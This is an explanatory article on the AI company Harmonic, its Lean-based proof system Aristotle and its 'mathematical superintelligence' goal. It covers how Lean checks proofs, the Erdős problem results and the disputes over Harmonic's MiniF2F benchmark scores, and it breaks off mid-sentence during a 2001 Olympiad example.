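# Harmonic and its goal of "mathematical superintelligence"

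## What is Harmonic, and why was it founded?

Harmonic is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded it in 2023. Tenev is also the chief executive of Robinhood, an online stock-trading company. Harmonic's product is Aristotle, an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The company's long-term goal is "mathematical superintelligence", its term for AI that is better at mathematics than people are.

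In January 2026 Harmonic had fewer than 30 employees and hoped to reach between 50 and 75, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026), and developers could still connect to Aristotle for free. By late October Harmonic was charging by usage. It had also extended Aristotle from mathematics to checking software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

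### The founders and their reasons

Tenev came to mathematics through physics. In a February 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, he recalled arriving at Stanford with questions about string theory, which the physicists kept sending him to the mathematics department to answer. He earned his degree there and began a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao taught his first-year analysis course. He left after one year. Tenev called himself a dropout on a 2024 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*. Caproasia's *United States AI Math Startup Harmonic AI Raised $100 Million in Series B Funding* credits him with a UCLA master's degree, which is compatible with leaving a doctorate early. Achim studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon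 and was a doctoral candidate at Stanford. He then co-founded Helm.ai, which makes software for self-driving cars, and was its chief technology officer.

The known details of Harmonic's founding come from its two founders and their investors. In *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*, published in September 2024, the venture investor Jan Hammer wrote that both men had become fascinated by using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Harmonic's page about itself, *Building the world’s most advanced reasoning engine*, similarly says that the two founders asked on the same day whether AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics "and prove it got them right".

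Achim gave two reasons on Sequoia's podcast for starting Harmonic in 2023. The first was that language models had become good at proposing sensible next steps in a proof. He and a friend had talked in 2015 and 2016 about using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to prove theorems, but no AI system of the time was good at choosing a step from infinitely many possibilities, whereas a move in the board game Go only has to be chosen from a limited number of points. The second reason was that Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, had matured and attracted an enthusiastic community of mathematicians. Tenev recalls that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and Lean 4, the current version of the language, both arrived at about the time the company started. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Lean 4, by Achim's account, officially in September. When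 Harmonic announced a funding round in September 2024, it wrote that it had set out "about a year ago", which fits the later date better.

The founders' deeper reason was a worry about what would happen if AI became good at mathematics. Achim described the company's founding thought experiment to The Cognitive Revolution. Models had gone from doing elementary-school mathematics poorly in 2022 to doing high-school mathematics poorly in 2023. Suppose the trend continued for ten years and someone asked a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that was unproven in 2023. The model might return 100,000 pages. Achim thought one might as well throw them in the trash, because they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could understand them anyway.

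This led the founders to make two bets. One was that people could trust and digest an AI's proofs if the AI wrote them in a language that a machine can check. The other was that such a language would also make training more efficient, since the checker can mark a model's attempts without human help. Achim thinks Harmonic has won both bets, but he seems only half right about the first. A checker catches hidden mistakes, but a 100,000-page proof is still hard to digest even when it is certainly correct. Achim replies that a reader of Lean can jump from any term to its definition and follow the argument in as much detail as they like. That helps with understanding individual steps, but less with seeing the point of the whole proof.

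### Who runs it

Achim is chief executive and Tenev is executive chairman, and both founders sit on the board. Tenev and Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO’s AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* (2025) both describe his role as non-operating.

Harmonic's own publicity slightly obscured Tenev's role in founding it. The company first showed its work to the public in June 2024, in a launch post that called it a "commercial research lab" and reported a first benchmark score. The headline of the accompanying press release described the firm as "Backed by Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev", as if he were an outside investor, although the same release quotes him as co-founder and executive chairman. Another Harmonic release used the same phrase. In January 2026, Axios wrote that Harmonic had "launched in 2024 with backing from" Tenev, which is slightly wrong about both the founding year and his role.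 Harmonic gave no reason for the wording. One plausible guess is that Tenev wanted some visible distance from the lab because he was the sitting head of a listed company. His launch announcement, quoted in Benzinga's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Announces Launch Of Harmonic AI Research Lab*, stressed that the lab was "wholly separate from Robinhood".

### Why language models get things wrong

That announcement presented Harmonic as an answer to hallucination, the field's word for a false statement that an AI model presents as true. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

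Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a language model learns to produce text that resembles an enormous body of existing text. Producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, and they show that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging them. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model judges statements about them poorly unless the training text repeats those facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage can be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. Later training is supposed to reduce the problem, but most of the tests that developers optimize for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses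 will outscore one that admits ignorance.

To explain what sets Harmonic apart, Axios noted that language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any model that learns to imitate a body of text, whether or not it predicts the next token. The argument applies less directly to mathematics than to some other subjects. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for the first stage of training to produce hallucinations about systematic facts such as arithmetic.

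Models still make mathematical mistakes, because they can learn a rule imperfectly and because a single wrong step can invalidate a long proof. If each step of a 1,000-step argument independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being correct. This is the difficulty in Achim's thought experiment, and it gets worse as proofs get longer.

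Harmonic's remedy is to keep the guessing and add a checker. Achim said in 2026 that the part of Aristotle that sketches informal arguments makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". These mistakes don't affect the final proof as long as the checker catches them.

### How Lean checks a proof

The checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. He now works at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and is chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). According to Tenev, de Moura is not a mathematician and wanted a better tool for proving that software behaves as it should. Surprisingly many mathematicians then adopted it.

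Achim demonstrated the idea to a New York Times reporter in 2024, with a puzzle that opens The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?*, a reprint of the reporter's story. Fill a 10-by-10 table with any hundred numbers. Note the smallest number in each row and the largest in each column. Can the largest of those row minimums ever be greater than the smallest of the column maximums? Aristotle answered "No", which is correct. The reason takes three lines:

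1. Let *a* be the largest row minimum, *b* the smallest column maximum, and *x* the number where that row and that column cross.
2. Then *a* ≤ *x*, because *a* is the smallest number in its row, and *x* ≤ *b*, because *b* is the largest number in its column.
3. So *a* ≤ *b*.

An ordinary chatbot might also have said "No", as the reporter pointed out, and on a yes-or-no question a coin is right half the time. Testing examples would not settle the matter either, since there are infinitely many tables. What Aristotle added was a program in Lean that proves the answer for all of them. The reporter called that program detailed. A bare version, for illustration, can be as short as this:

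```
theorem rows_le_columns
    (t : Fin 10 → Fin 10 → ℝ) (r c : Fin 10 → ℝ)
    (hr : ∀ i j, r i ≤ t i j)
    (hc : ∀ i j, t i j ≤ c j) :
    ∀ i j, r i ≤ c j :=
  fun i j => le_trans (hr i j) (hc i j)
```

`t` is the table, `r` is the list of row minimums and `c` is the list of column maximums. The `hr` line is the assumption that no number in a row is smaller than that row's minimum, and the `hc` line is the assumption that no number in a column is larger than that column's maximum. The next part is the claim that every row minimum is at most every column maximum, which implies that the largest row minimum is at most the smallest column maximum. The last line is the proof, and everything before it is the formal statement.

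A program can be a proof because of how Lean uses types. A type says what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a compiler (the software that checks and translates a program) rejects a program that supplies text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a value of that type is a proof of the statement. A theorem works like a function. Its assumptions are the types of the inputs and its conclusion is the type of the output, so writing a function of that type that compiles proves that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The last line of the example joins the two inequalities for row `i` and column `j` with `le_trans`, the rule that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. If the final ≤ in the claim is changed to <, Lean rejects the program. The changed claim is false, since the two sides are equal in a table of a hundred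 equal numbers.

Lean's kernel, the part that does the final checking, is small enough that many people have gone over it closely. Achim compares it to an arbiter in chess. A theorem is a claim that one position can be reached from another, a proof is the list of moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rule book. Besides Lean's built-in logic, the rule book has three axioms. One lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third is a technical rule about grouping objects that count as equivalent. A person who distrusts Aristotle therefore has to trust the kernel and read the formal statement, but doesn't need to retrace Aristotle's reasoning.

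Mathlib saves people from having to build every proof up from three axioms. It is a free library of mathematics in Lean, with contributions from thousands of mathematicians and students, and a proof can use any theorem in it, as the example uses `le_trans`. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited the Mathlib theorem for that fact. Because Lean checks each part separately, people who have never met can also split up a problem, solve the pieces and combine them with confidence, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes. The library had gaps when Harmonic started. Tenev complained in 2024 that it had very little geometry and leaned toward the abstract, and Achim said that its general, compact style was poorly suited to training a system to solve problems.

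### From plain English to Lean

Most people do not write their questions in Lean. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language, and in 2024 Tenev did not think it was reliable yet. He said a system should be able to turn a description of, for example, a baseball team throwing balls to one another into Lean code on the fly, and he expected that to take several more years. By February 2026, he said he knew of no competitor as good at autoformalization as Harmonic, and Achim reported that users were uploading the full text of mathematics papers and getting a formal version after a few runs.

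Translation can also introduce errors that the checker misses. Tenev says Lean's guarantee holds only if there is no bug in the kernel or in "how you've set up the statement". Suppose a translator garbled Achim's puzzle and asked whether the *smallest* row minimum can exceed the *largest* column maximum. The answer would still be "No", and Lean would accept a valid proof of it, but the claim would be much weaker than the one Achim asked about. Another example came up in the 2026 interview, whose host had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love". Aristotle declined on the ground that the statement was philosophical. Tenev remarked that the first version would have built a theory around the phrase and returned a correct proof. That proof would have applied only to the definitions Aristotle had made up for "all" and "love".

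The same step now matters to Harmonic's paying customers. *Aristotle*, Harmonic's product page, shows a programmer typing a requirement in plain English, "The response is never longer than the request", and the AI writing the Lean theorem for it. Lean then checks the proof, but a person still has to read the theorem and judge whether it means what the programmer meant.

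## What did Harmonic mean by "mathematical superintelligence", and does its argument hold?

From its first public statements, Harmonic used "mathematical superintelligence" (MSI) both for its goal, AI that is better at mathematics than people, and for technology it already had.

| Source | Wording | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, launch post, June 2024 | Harmonic "is building mathematical superintelligence" | Goal |
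| Harmonic, press release, June 2024 | MSI "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations" | Existing technology |
| Harmonic, funding post, September 2024 | "artificial intelligence with mathematical capabilities superior to that of humans" | Goal |
| Tenev in The Star, September 2024 | "as smart as the collection of all the mathematicians in the world" | Goal |
| Harmonic, press release, July 2025 | "Aristotle's use of MSI verifies accuracy" | Existing technology |
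| The same release | "designed to solve mathematical problems at a level far exceeding human capabilities" | Goal |

Harmonic uses "mathematical superintelligence" both for its goal, where it means superior ability, and as a label, where it means reliability. A system can have either without the other. A program that proves nothing harder than 2 + 2 = 4 never makes a mistake, while great mathematicians sometimes publish errors. In June 2024 Aristotle still failed on 17% of its benchmark problems, even with help from computer algebra software, so "superintelligence" was a strange name for what it could do. The July 2025 release uses both senses within a few lines, so a reader could easily think Harmonic was already selling the superior ability it was still working toward, when it was selling reliability.

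The founders also described goals of differing difficulty. On Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2024, Tenev described an AI that could solve problems better than any one person and give Terence Tao "a run for his money". He thought that was a couple of years away. Matching the combined ability of all the world's mathematicians would be much harder, since no individual knows more than a small part of the subject.

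### The argument for starting with mathematics

The founders made their fullest case on the same podcast. It goes roughly like this:

1. **Mathematics underlies science and engineering.** People use it to model everything from atoms to black holes. It also lets two people agree on ground rules and then derive conclusions that neither can dispute.
2. **Lean gives an objective signal.** Every attempt at a proof either passes or fails.
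3. **Checked proofs become training data.** Achim said that Harmonic could use almost no data except what it generated itself. The system starts with very simple theorems and works up to harder ones.
4. **The loop has no ceiling.** An AI that learns a board game by playing against itself can eventually reach the best possible strategy, and then it has nothing left to learn. Mathematics always has harder problems.
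5. **The skill carries over.** People who are very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and the founders expected the same of AI.

Tenev compared the plan to the step from AlphaGo, a Go-playing AI that learned partly from human games, to AlphaZero, which learned only from games against itself. He argued that the quality of text on the internet limits how clever a model trained on that text can become, so a system has to produce most of its own data to surpass human mathematicians.

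Achim himself pointed out the main difficulty, which is that Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the system is "getting closer to the answer". If an AI fails at a hard problem a thousand times, every attempt gets the same mark, including any that were one idea short of a proof. Lean can confirm that individual steps are valid, but a valid step may not help prove the result. The system therefore needs a long series of problems, each only slightly harder than the ones it can already solve.

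Tenev's method was to rank problems by how many lines of Lean their solutions take, and to break long problems into shorter pieces. Line count is at best a rough guide to difficulty. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion Nguyễn (2025) started on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Timothy Chow argued that length isn't the main thing that makes a problem hard. Many unsolved conjectures presumably have fairly short proofs that nobody has found.

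The claim that mathematics has no ceiling is true in one sense. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician in that discussion, cited a theorem of logic: for any number B, some provable statement has a shortest proof at least B times as long as the statement itself. James Hanson replied that the statements produced this way are artificial, and that no theorem guarantees an endless supply of interesting hard problems. Even if the supply is endless, an AI may still stop making progress, because each new level of difficulty could require far more computing power than the last. Achim told Sequoia Capital that there was no fundamental limit on the speed of improvement and that it was "really just about how much compute you put in".

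The founders had less evidence that mathematical skill would carry over to other fields. Tenev offered himself as an example, having studied little but mathematics and then found code and contracts easy to pick up. But one person's success is weak evidence, and if people who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at engineering, that may only be because the same talents help with both. Achim had a better argument because it was about machines. Training language models on computer code was already known to improve their scores on reasoning tests. The founders disagreed on how far the effect would reach. Tenev thought that even history essays were within scope, and Achim answered, "We'll see."

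Harmonic also expected MSI to make AI safer. It wrote in its launch post that models with transparent, automatically checkable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe in ways that the current generation of models are not". Checking protects people from an AI's mistakes in reasoning, which matters a great deal in aircraft control software. But it doesn't limit what people do with correct answers, so a thief could still exploit a valid proof that a cipher is weak.

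### What the guarantee covers

In 2024, Achim gave the New York Times reporter a more careful version of the company's promise: "If the system can output an answer, it is basically guaranteed to be correct." This guarantee applies only when the system produces an answer, so it did not help the user on the 17% of benchmark problems that Aristotle failed. Returning no proof is still better than returning a wrong one, and in this sense Harmonic could fairly say that it had eliminated hallucinations.

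The guarantee also depends on the formal statement, as Tenev acknowledged, and so did Aristotle's best-known result of 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on number 124, and within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted. Tenev announced that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", as Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) reported.

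The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. List the powers of each one. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. Can you make every sufficiently large whole number by adding up entries from the lists, using each entry at most once? Erdős asked this about any bases *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ for which

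1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The answer is yes, and a proof is short:

1. Merge the lists and sort them. For 3, 4 and 7 this gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on.
2. Go through the merged list in order. Suppose the entries so far add up to *S* and can make every whole number from 0 to *S*. If the next entry *x* is at most *S* + 1, then adding it to the collection makes every number up to *S* + *x* possible.
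3. The next entry is always small enough. For each base *d*, let *d*ᵐ be its first power not yet used. The powers of *d* already used add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), because *x* is the smallest unused entry in any list. Adding this up over all the bases gives *S* ≥ *x* − 1.

The rule in step 2 is part of a known result, Brown's criterion. Bloom judged the problem to be at the level of a mathematics competition. He doubted that many people had seriously tried it, and thought it might have appeared in a competition and so in Aristotle's training data.

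In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996) had asked a harder question: whether the lists can still make all but finitely many whole numbers after you remove the 1s and any fixed number of the powers that follow. They required the bases to have no common factor, because if every base were even, for example, every sum would be even too. The short proof fails without the 1s. The bases 3, 4 and 7 can then no longer make 1, 2 or 5, and a proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop.

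Erdős left out these conditions when he restated the problem in two collections in 1997, and Aristotle proved the 1997 version. Alexeev, quoted on Hacker News, said Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements in Lean, credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and gave no solution for the harder one.

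So Lean checked the proof correctly, and the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked. But he had asked two questions, and it took people who knew the 1996 paper to notice which one Aristotle had answered. For number 480, the Lean statement itself was wrong, and according to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof that depended on the error. Baez had been looking at Harmonic's boast that a beta version of Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". That description makes the results sound more impressive than they were.

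Still, the guarantee meant that the discussion could move straight to the result's significance. One mathematician quoted on Hacker News wrote that such a short proof would normally have seemed suspicious, since Erdős and three strong co-authors had apparently missed it, but Lean had accepted it, so "clearly it just works!"

### Beyond mathematics

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean. Angela Fan, a research scientist at Meta, told the New York Times that things are "very different" outside mathematics, where there is often no absolute right or wrong for an AI to learn from. David Silver of Google DeepMind, whose colleagues had just built their own theorem-proving system, agreed but said the physical world also has checkable truths, such as the speed of sound. He said an AI that gets feedback from the world can keep improving.

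Silver's reply is a good reason to think that AI can learn outside mathematics, but it doesn't extend Harmonic's guarantee there. Experiments are slow and imprecise, and they test only some cases, while a proof covers all of them. Even Silver's example, that sound travels at 343 meters per second, is true for air at about 20°C, but sound travels faster in warmer air and much faster in water. Harmonic named medical technology among the industries where MSI would be critical. A Lean proof could show that an insulin pump's software follows its specification, but not that the specified dose is right for the patient.

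### The forecasts

In 2024, Sequoia Capital described the founders as optimistic that AI would solve major open problems, perhaps including Millennium Prize problems, within five to ten years. AI solved major open problems in about two years.

Tenev's own guesses were more precise. He thought an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem with human help in 2028 and unaided in 2029. When the hosts asked about an easier one, he said the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, "might be 2026". He guessed 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis.

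On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force pushes it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Tenev had predicted the year of the Navier–Stokes result correctly, but the Riemann proof came three years earlier than he expected. He was slightly too optimistic about Harmonic, which he said might win the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Aristotle reached gold-medal level a year later.

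### Did the bet on specialized training pay off?

Harmonic chose to teach an AI mathematics directly, while larger companies mostly expected mathematical ability to emerge as they scaled up general models. In 2026 the larger companies got to the famous problems first.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a new internal model that did unusually well on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". About 10,000 copies worked together as agents and had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI didn't say there whether the model was general-purpose. It had said that an earlier model, which disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in May, was general-purpose. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, that reasoning model wasn't trained specifically for mathematics. Claude is also a general-purpose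 model.

People contributed a great deal to both Millennium results. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

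This is strong evidence that an AI doesn't need to specialize in mathematics to do important new mathematics. It is weaker evidence against training on mathematics, because a general-purpose model may also have had plenty of that training. The competition was also unequal, since an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars, and Harmonic is a far smaller company. If progress depends mostly on compute, as Achim said, whoever had the most was always likely to have the advantage. His remark about code also counts against Harmonic's plan, because if training on one subject improves reasoning in others, a general model gains mathematical ability from everything else it learns.

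Harmonic's system, Aristotle, meanwhile played a supporting role in work on Erdős Problem 728. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved the problem in January 2026 using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto then used Aristotle to certify the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By September OpenAI could do this kind of checking with its own model, GPT-6 Astra, which translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours.

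### Did the bet on Lean pay off?

The bet on Lean looks much better. OpenAI and Anthropic both used it for their largest results, including the proofs they released in November that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw this as a step toward solving the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Lean has also changed how mathematicians announce their work. Lance Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that they now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

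These successes don't settle whether Lean also makes training more efficient, as Harmonic had hoped. In OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, Lean was used only after the agents had found their proof. OpenAI didn't say there whether Lean-checked proofs had helped train the model.

The case for trusting a machine-checked proof, however, has been tested in a situation very close to the one Achim first imagined. His founding thought experiment was a 100,000-page AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people might as well throw away. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians accepted it within a day, after independent experts had run it through several proof checkers. They still had to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis is short and famous, so this was far easier than reading the proof.

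Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, objects that a proof used to both certify that a theorem was true and let another person see why. He argues that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose 616,000 lines of Lean no human had read in full when he wrote, only certifies the result, and that nothing should count as mathematics until a person has understood it. The Riemann proof is even harder to learn from. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

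## What did Aristotle's 83% and 90% scores on MiniF2F show?

Harmonic's first public evidence of Aristotle's ability was its score on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) proposed the benchmark in *MiniF2F* as a common test for AI systems that use different proof checkers. "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal" because a system receives a formal statement and has to return a formal proof, without needing to translate anything from English.

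MiniF2F's 488 problems are split at random into two halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Developers use the 244 validation problems to tune a system while they build it, and save the 244 test problems to measure the result. Each half has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 60 from two American contests, 130 from a collection of exercises graded by difficulty, and 34 from other school and undergraduate material.

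Some of the problems are easy. One asks for a proof that if *a*² + *b*² = 2, then *ab* ≤ 1. This follows because (*a* − *b*)² is never negative, and the Lean proof is a single command with three hints. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) says other problems may need more than a thousand lines, and argues that a percentage alone is therefore not very informative. MiniF2F also makes some problems easier than they were for contestants. When the original problem asks for a number, the formal statement usually includes the answer and leaves only the proof, which Zheng and colleagues admitted is sometimes much easier.

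### The scores

In June 2024, Harmonic reported that Aristotle solved 83% of the problems when it could hand simple subproblems to a computer algebra system, software that manipulates equations and computes exact answers. When Aristotle had to write the whole proof in Lean, it solved 63%. In July, Harmonic announced a score of 90% in *One month in*. Harmonic called this an improvement on the 83%, so Aristotle could probably still use algebra software, but the company didn't confirm this or give a new score for Lean alone.

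A computer algebra system doesn't produce a proof that Lean can check. Harmonic wrote that Aristotle used these systems "in a trusted way", which presumably means that it accepted their answers without checking them. The systems are usually right, but they can make mistakes, such as canceling a factor that might be zero. Harmonic's promise of guaranteed accuracy therefore fully applied only to the 63%.

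Harmonic had also rewritten the benchmark's statements in Lean 4 and corrected many of them, including some that errors had made trivial or impossible to prove. It then split the 488 problems into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing.

Harmonic gave three accounts of how it chose the two small sets. According to the June announcement, as quoted on a Lean forum at the time by Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, the validation problems came from the original validation half and the test problems from the original test half. The version now on Harmonic's site leaves this out. In July the company wrote that it had split all 488 problems "uniformly randomly". A day later Aidan Swope, a Harmonic employee, wrote on the forum that both sets came from the original test half. The choice of method probably made little difference to the scores, since the original halves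 were about equally difficult, but the conflicting accounts left outsiders unsure which earlier results to compare the scores with.

A set of 48 problems is small. Here is what each percentage amounts to:

| Announced | Setting | Score | Solved, out of 48 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Lean and computer algebra | 83% | about 40 | 70–91% |
| June 2024 | Lean alone | 63% | about 30 | 48–75% |
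| July 2024 | Not stated | 90% | about 43 | 78–95% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage, and treat the 48 problems as a random sample of similar ones. The rise from 83% to 90% was about three problems. Aristotle may have improved a great deal in that month, but three problems are weak evidence of it. Algebra software made a difference of about ten problems in June, which is much harder to explain by luck.

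Harmonic compared Aristotle with earlier systems on the validation problems, and forum users took the 90% to be a validation score as well. Developers choose between versions of a system partly by their validation scores, so the chosen version tends to do slightly better on those problems than on new ones. Neither announcement gave a separate score for the 48 test problems. The 90% score also doesn't show whether Aristotle could solve IMO problems, because only three of the validation problems came from the IMO. Aristotle missed about five problems, so it could have failed all three and still scored 90%. Harmonic didn't say how many of the three Aristotle solved.

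Even so, 90% was a very high score for 2024. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compiles selected results in which no other system passed 78%, the bottom of Aristotle's interval, until April 2025, and none reached 90% until July 2025. But those systems had to produce complete formal proofs, which Aristotle may not have had to do. When Aristotle used Lean alone, its lead was much shorter. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a small Chinese model, scored 63.5% on the full test half in August 2024.

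### The argument on the Lean forum

Rute wrote in June that parts of the announcement "frankly look suspicious". In July he added that Harmonic was probably doing good work underneath "all the shady and bad stuff". Swope, who said he worked at Harmonic, replied the same day.

One of Rute's complaints was that Harmonic had published no paper. Swope said the company wanted to release one but had been focusing on fast-moving research.

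Rute also objected that Harmonic still called its altered benchmark "MiniF2F", which he expected to cause "so much confusion". Harmonic had renamed the individual problems too, which made them hard to match with the originals. Swope restored the original problem names within hours and pointed out that anyone could rearrange the problems into the old halves. He didn't take up Rute's suggestion of a new title, such as "MiniF2F Resampled". The next day, Daily Nous' *New AI Venture Focuses on Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) confused the two versions. It reported Aristotle's 90% but described MiniF2F in the words of the 2021 paper, as a "unified cross-system benchmark", although Harmonic's version existed only in Lean.

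Rute was bothered by the comparison with earlier systems because those systems had attempted different problems. Swope answered that Harmonic's small sets and the original halves were all random samples, so the comparison was unbiased, though he agreed that small samples made the results noisier. This is a good answer about how Harmonic selected problems, but it doesn't address the rewriting, which could have made a given problem harder or easier than the version other systems attempted.

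Rute's most substantial criticism was that Harmonic had moved 80% of the benchmark into its training set and, as he understood it, had people write proofs for most of those problems. Aristotle could then practice on problems from the same sources as those it would be tested on. Swope replied that Harmonic wanted to evaluate Aristotle on problems it had not seen, whereas earlier work had trained on the validation half. Rute said he knew of no paper in which a system had been trained on that half in the usual sense. Other developers let their systems attempt the validation problems and learn from their successful attempts, without human proofs, and could still use the test half as unseen problems.

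Swope said that handwritten proofs had become a "vanishing fraction" of Harmonic's data, most of which was synthetic. But he did not doubt that training on the same proofs would improve other developers' models, so it is hard to tell how much of Aristotle's lead came from a better method and how much from better training data. Rute himself assumed that even with those proofs, the other systems would have fallen short of 90%.

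Harmonic also hadn't disclosed how much searching Aristotle did for each proof. A system that makes more attempts solves more problems. The model that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2021 solved 24.6% of the test problems with one attempt each and 29.2% with eight. Some later systems made tens of thousands of attempts. When another forum user asked about this, Swope said he couldn't discuss parts of the approach yet, but that it was "fancier" than generating a proof and seeing whether it compiled.

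Rute thanked Swope and wrote that he had gone from suspicion to "mere annoyance". That seems about right, since Swope had answered politely and fixed what he could in a day, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the scores.

### The case for new problems

The contest questions and their solutions had also been on the internet for years, so a language model might have read the solutions during its early training. Changing the split could not solve this problem. Joseph Myers, who took part in the same discussion, argued that the best remedy was to test systems on new problems. Many olympiads set new ones every year, so a developer only has to make sure that its training data (apart from synthetic data) predates the contest.

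Swope agreed that it was hard to know how much old solutions helped Aristotle. He said he would be surprised if they made much difference, since writing a Lean proof is quite different from writing one in English. He reported that Aristotle did about as well on unpublished problems written by Harmonic, though the company had not yet measured this. He said it planned to use newly released contest problems.

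Google DeepMind did this first. On July 25, 2024, about two weeks after Harmonic announced its 90%, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported results on that year's six IMO problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also writes proofs in Lean, solved three, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions.

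Six problems are an even smaller sample than 48, and the systems had easier conditions than the contestants in some ways. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Still, this result was better evidence of mathematical ability than Harmonic's. The problems were new, Google DeepMind had no say in choosing them, and AlphaProof had to find the answers as well as prove them. It also solved a problem that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

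### The Olympiad demonstration

Harmonic had shown an IMO problem too. In July 2024, Harmonic published Aristotle's unedited Lean proof for Problem 6 of the 2001 contest. The problem gives four whole numbers with *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > 0 and

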